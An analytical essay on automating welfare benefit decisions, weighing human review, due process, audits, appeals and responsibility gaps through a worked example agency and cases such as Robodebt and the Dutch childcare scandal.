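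In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi (2024) dispute two common arguments for automation, that people decide so badly that machines must be better and that people and machines together will be better than people alone. They think machines change what the decision is about. A database records what someone did but not why, so the decision shifts towards whatever staff can count, and emotion and moral judgement are lost. They also accept that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. Their argument therefore supports letting an officer decide some claims from the beginning much more strongly than it supports having her approve the software's refusals.

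An agency can also lose discretion only where the law grants it. If the housing statute sets a fixed income limit, no officer may waive it, however long she spends on the file. Dutch childcare officials opened the files but had no authority to reduce a repayment demand.

An institution that wants discretion must employ people to exercise it, because audits, reports and compensation cannot produce it. A legislature can, however, reduce the need for discretion. If a benefit is worth 2,000 a year and stops entirely at an income of 20,000, somebody who earns 20,100 loses all of it. If the benefit instead fell by half of any income above the limit, she would lose only 50 and would have much less need for an officer's leniency.

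### Whether due process needs a human being

Pasquale thinks a human decision-maker is part of due process, the fair procedure that a government owes people before it takes something from them. He starts from cases in which American courts required a minimum of procedure even though little was at stake. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a school suspending pupils for ten days or less must tell them the charges and, if they deny the charges, explain its evidence and let them give their side. His own minimum has four parts: a person can explain her case, a human being judges it, she receives an explanation of the judgement, and she can appeal. He would require all four except in the most trivial or routine cases.

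He concedes that, as far as he can tell, no final court has decided whether the judge must be human. He infers that the judge must be, because all the earlier cases concerned people facing other people. This is weak evidence, since judges in 1975 were not thinking of any other kind of decision-maker and so had no reason to rule one out.

His better argument is that an official can know what it is like to lose the rent money, or to feel ashamed in front of a stranger, and software cannot. He borrows "role-reversibility" from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, meaning that in a democracy the people who judge should also be open to judgement. The housing officer might lose her job and claim housing benefit next year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility has value even if it does not make decisions more accurate.

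Protecting that value could mean more wrong refusals. Suppose officers working without software would wrongly refuse 2,500 people a year, against the software's 1,500. A legislature that insisted on officers would give every claimant a judge who could one day be in her position, but it would also leave another 1,000 people a year without money they were owed. Huq, who denies that there is a general right to a human decision, would presumably prefer the software. Pasquale writes that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if they would be better off according to some utilitarian forecasts. The disagreement is about whether a fair procedure is worth having apart from its results, so better data on error rates would not end it.

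Pasquale's exception for routine cases might allow a compromise, but it could also exempt so many cases that his rule would rarely apply. Refusing an applicant on grounds of income is one of the most routine decisions the example agency makes, and it may lead to the woman's eviction.

### Staff who refuse or raise the alarm

A policy carried out by fifty officers needs the cooperation of all fifty, and any of them may object. Robodebt could grow so quickly because it no longer needed an officer to investigate each case.

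Officers can also notice a fault early. Suppose the twelvefold rule causes 600 of the example agency's 1,500 wrongful refusals. Officers who read every refusal would see two or three of these each working day. An auditor who drew 500 refusals at the end of the year would find about ten, some eleven months old. The officers would therefore notice the fault much sooner, provided that the file shows the wages were overdue.

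A reviewer's warning also helps only if someone senior is willing to listen. Staff warned their managers about Robodebt, but the scheme went ahead. Evidence on how often such warnings succeed is mostly anecdotal, so it is hard to say how much protection an agency loses by removing the people who might raise them.

Automation leaves fewer people with the power to object. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe how AI can shift discretion towards IT experts and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise. Some of them consider only the technical benefits and do not see preventing harm as their job. The analyst who wrote the twelvefold rule could have refused, but she never meets a claimant and thought the rule was lawful.

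Pasquale hopes that the officials who now hear cases will be allies of claimants, because automation threatens them too. In the short run they may enjoy the shortcuts that software offers. But the less they think about each case, the harder it becomes to justify employing them, so he thinks they benefit when courts insist on reasoned decisions. Officials who defend their jobs may well defend claimants too, but they may also defend slow procedures that do claimants no good.

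An agency can replace part of the warning with an alarm. It could stop the software from refusing claims under a particular rule, and send them to staff instead, whenever appeals against that rule succeeded too often. The threshold would have to be set carefully. If 600 people a year are wrongly refused under the twelvefold rule, a tenth of them appeal and four-fifths of those win, the agency loses 48 of these appeals a year, or four a month. An alarm set at 20 a month would never go off. Even a sensitive alarm would miss a fault whose victims never appeal.

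### Knowing what an ordinary claim looks like

An appeal reviewer who reads "these are last year's wages" should know that employers sometimes pay late, what a payslip for arrears looks like and how the statute treats them. An auditor needs this knowledge even more, because no claimant has told her what is wrong with the file.

People usually learn such things by handling ordinary claims. Before it bought the software, the example agency would have needed 25 officers to decide its 100,000 claims at half an hour each. Afterwards it needs three to hear 3,000 appeals. Those three are probably experienced at first, but ten years later they may all be recruits who have never decided an ordinary claim and who know claimants mainly as people who complain.

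Green cites scholars who fear that automation significantly reduces public agencies' expertise, which is part of what makes their decisions legitimate. The fear is plausible, but there is little direct evidence from benefits offices.

Case reviewers do not necessarily preserve the knowledge either. An officer who approves 120 refusals a day mostly learns how to approve refusals, and she would learn more from deciding a dozen claims herself before seeing the software's answer. An agency can arrange that without giving up automation, much as Finnish Customs gives its staff some cases that its software could have decided.

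### Someone to blame

A case reviewer immediately gives the public someone to blame, but it is often the wrong person, which is why Elish called such workers moral crumple zones. Philosophers have worried about the opposite problem, in which nobody deserves the blame.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this as a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally blame a person for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control it. A machine that changes its behaviour by learning may do things that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control. Matthias concluded that people must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes no person is responsible for what the machines do.

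The twelvefold rule does not fit his description, because anyone who reads it can predict how it will treat a late payment. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that learning machines did not create the gap, since bureaucracies and companies can also cause harm for which every individual has a decent excuse. Da Silva (2024) likewise notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that philosophers discuss such gaps in governments and corporations as well as in technology.

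Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias identified only one of four responsibility gaps, the lack of anyone who deserves blame. The other three arise when public agencies cannot explain their decisions to citizens, when professionals, such as a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnosis, cannot explain their own reasoning, and when engineers do not feel obliged to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the first gap matters because people with a good excuse have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Angry people may also look for a scapegoat.

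In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts replies to the idea of a responsibility gap into a range, from doubting that such gaps exist, through accepting them calmly, to serious concern. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, takes the sceptical side and distinguishes having nobody to blame from not knowing whom to blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, somebody had left the doors open, somebody had failed to check them, and the ship's designers had made mistakes too. They were all to blame, though it was hard to divide the blame among them.

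The chapter then argues that people can be responsible for something they no longer control. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist cannot steer at that moment, but she knew the risk and chose to drive. Someone who uses an autonomous system is responsible in the same way if she knows, or ought to know, what harm it may do.

By this reasoning, the example agency's head of benefits is responsible for the wrongful refusals because she approved the software knowing that it would make mistakes. The comparison is a little unfair to her, since the driver could have taken a bus, but every way of deciding 100,000 claims will wrongly refuse somebody. It seems fairer to ask whether she took reasonable care, for example by finding out how the software treated irregular pay. The chapter allows that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm, but this exception is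 narrow for a benefits agency, which can foresee that some wages will be paid late.

The chapter also doubts that a gap would be a disaster. Blame helps prevent the harm from happening again and affirms that the victim matters, but other responses can do both. A programmer can correct the fault, and a funeral honours a dead soldier even if nobody is punished for his death. For the woman, a corrected rule, the arrears and an apology would probably do more than the analyst's dismissal. This works only if somebody has a reason to correct the rule, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that anybody does when everybody has an excuse.

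*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because certain choices are painful whichever way a person decides. An official who must give the last flat to one of two homeless families may be glad to let software choose. But the family that doesn't get it may reasonably want a person to have agonized over the decision.

Other philosophers look for the missing responsibility in the organisation. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* considers scandals in which each person contributed only a little, worked under pressure and only partly understood what was happening. Their individual shares of responsibility may add up to less than the wrong warrants. If the example agency's analyst, tester, head of benefits and quality controller each deserve a reprimand, four reprimands seem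 a small response to 1,500 families without rent money. But if the agency is an agent in its own right, it can bear the remaining responsibility.

A group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose an agency's three managers will launch the software only if its income rule is lawful and its testing was adequate. One thinks both conditions are met, another objects only to the testing, and the third objects only to the rule. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one, and the agency launches software that two of the three managers would have stopped. Philosophers of group agency, such as Christian List, use examples like this to argue that a group can hold a view of its own.

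List would let regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability for them. A program that multiplies by twelve is not a moral agent, so the agency in the example would have to accept liability for it.

The agency can pay the woman, but she may want something else from it. Pasquale objects to holding robots responsible because they cannot feel regret. An agency cannot feel regret either, and its money usually comes from taxpayers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules will be enough without any change in how people behave. Group responsibility is most convincing when particular people must also answer to a forum for their part, as the Finnish records make possible.

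### Counting on the example agency

Suppose the officer with four minutes per refusal catches a tenth of the wrongful ones. She corrects 150, compared with 120 corrected on appeal, and those claimants get their money on time. She will also make mistakes. If she wrongly reverses more than about one in 190 rightful refusals, she creates more errors than she removes, though an error in a claimant's favour does less harm than a wrongful refusal.

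The agency can use both her review and appeals. If a tenth of the remaining 1,350 people appeal and four-fifths of them win, appeals correct another 108.

Suppose an audit at the end of the first year leads the agency to remove a fault that causes 600 wrongful refusals a year. Everyone the fault would have affected later benefits without having to do anything. The 600 people already wrongly refused get nothing unless the agency traces them. The table shows how many people never have their refusals corrected over five years if the other error rates stay the same.

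| Arrangement | Extra work for staff | Never corrected in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | None | 6,900 |
| Four-minute review of every refusal, then appeals | One officer every year | 6,210 |
| Appeals, and an audit that removes the fault after the first year | One officer for at least six weeks | 4,692 |
| The same, and the agency traces and pays the first year's victims | Also the search for up to 600 people | 4,140 |
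| Half-hour review that catches 60 per cent, then appeals | Seven or eight officers every year | 2,760 |

The audit does about three times as much good as the four-minute review, but only if the agency acts on it. If the audit had less than about a 31 per cent chance of getting the fault removed, the officer's review would do more good on average. That possibility should be taken seriously, because the reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had no measurable effect for years.

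Careful reviewers do better than the audit, even when the agency acts on its findings. Supporters of institutional accountability are right about hurried reviewers, but their claim doesn't extend to all reviewers. However, seven or eight officers are expensive, and they would also pay some people wrongly. The comparison assumes the audit has only one fault to find. A second audit that removed another large fault would narrow the difference, while the officers would have to catch the same errors again every year.

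### Designs in between

An agency can bring back human review for some files. If officers take half an hour per file and are as accurate as in the earlier examples, it matters a great deal which files they review.

The example agency could let software grant claims and have officers check every refusal, or it could send officers only the claims that need judgement. Suppose that, as in the earlier figures, 5,000 refused claimants have irregular pay and 1,200 of them were wrongly refused. Officers who checked only these 5,000 would correct 720 wrongful refusals, four-fifths as many as they would by checking all 30,000 refusals, in a sixth of the time. They would wrongly pay 190 people instead of 1,425. Alternatively, staff could decide afresh a random 2 per cent of all claims, or 2,000 a year. The software would have refused about 600 of these, some 30 of them wrongly.

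| Files that officers handle | Officers needed | Wrongful refusals corrected | What the design restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refusals | 7 or 8 | 900 | Someone to question and to blame, early warning, discretion if the law grants it, and knowledge of refused claims |
| Refusals of people with irregular pay | 1 or 2 | 720 | The same, but only for these claimants and their kind of case |
| A random 2 per cent of all claims | Half of one | 18 | Working knowledge and some early warning |

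Random review by itself corrects almost no errors, but it is the only one of these designs that lets staff see ordinary successful claims. The agency could combine it with a review of irregular pay using fewer than two officers. The three officers who hear appeals could share the random claims, which would take about one working day in six and give them ordinary claims to compare with the appeals.

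Selecting cases for human judgement requires knowing which ones need it, and software usually makes the selection. Binns warns that using human judgement unevenly can create its own inequities. The sister who fed the children has a steady salary, so the software would never send her file to an officer, while a freelance designer with nothing unusual to explain would get half an hour of an officer's attention. The software might also miss the woman with the overdue wages if it looked only at the month in which she claimed. A box on the form, like the one German taxpayers have, would help both women if they knew what to write in it.

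Agencies might also let claimants choose between software and an officer. The GDPR already permits some automated decisions if the person explicitly consents. Pasquale distrusts such bargains. He imagines a state that pays disabled people an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program search their social media for signs that they can work and let it end their benefits without appeal. People in urgent need may not think far enough ahead to refuse.

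He also fears that those who refuse will come under suspicion. When a few job applicants list their grades, the rest lose little by leaving theirs out. Once half of them do, employers assume the worst about the others, who then have to list their grades too. Economists call this "unraveling".

The same could happen to claimants who ask for a person. Suppose 1,000 of the example agency's 100,000 claimants are dishonest, and that 500 dishonest and 4,500 honest claimants ask for an officer. Then one in ten of those who ask is dishonest, compared with about one in 190 of the rest. A fraud-detection program would soon learn to flag anyone who asks for an officer, although nine in ten of them are honest. The agency could withhold this information from the program, but it would still have to make the two routes equally quick, because a claimant who is behind on her rent will take a decision tonight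 over a better one in ten weeks.
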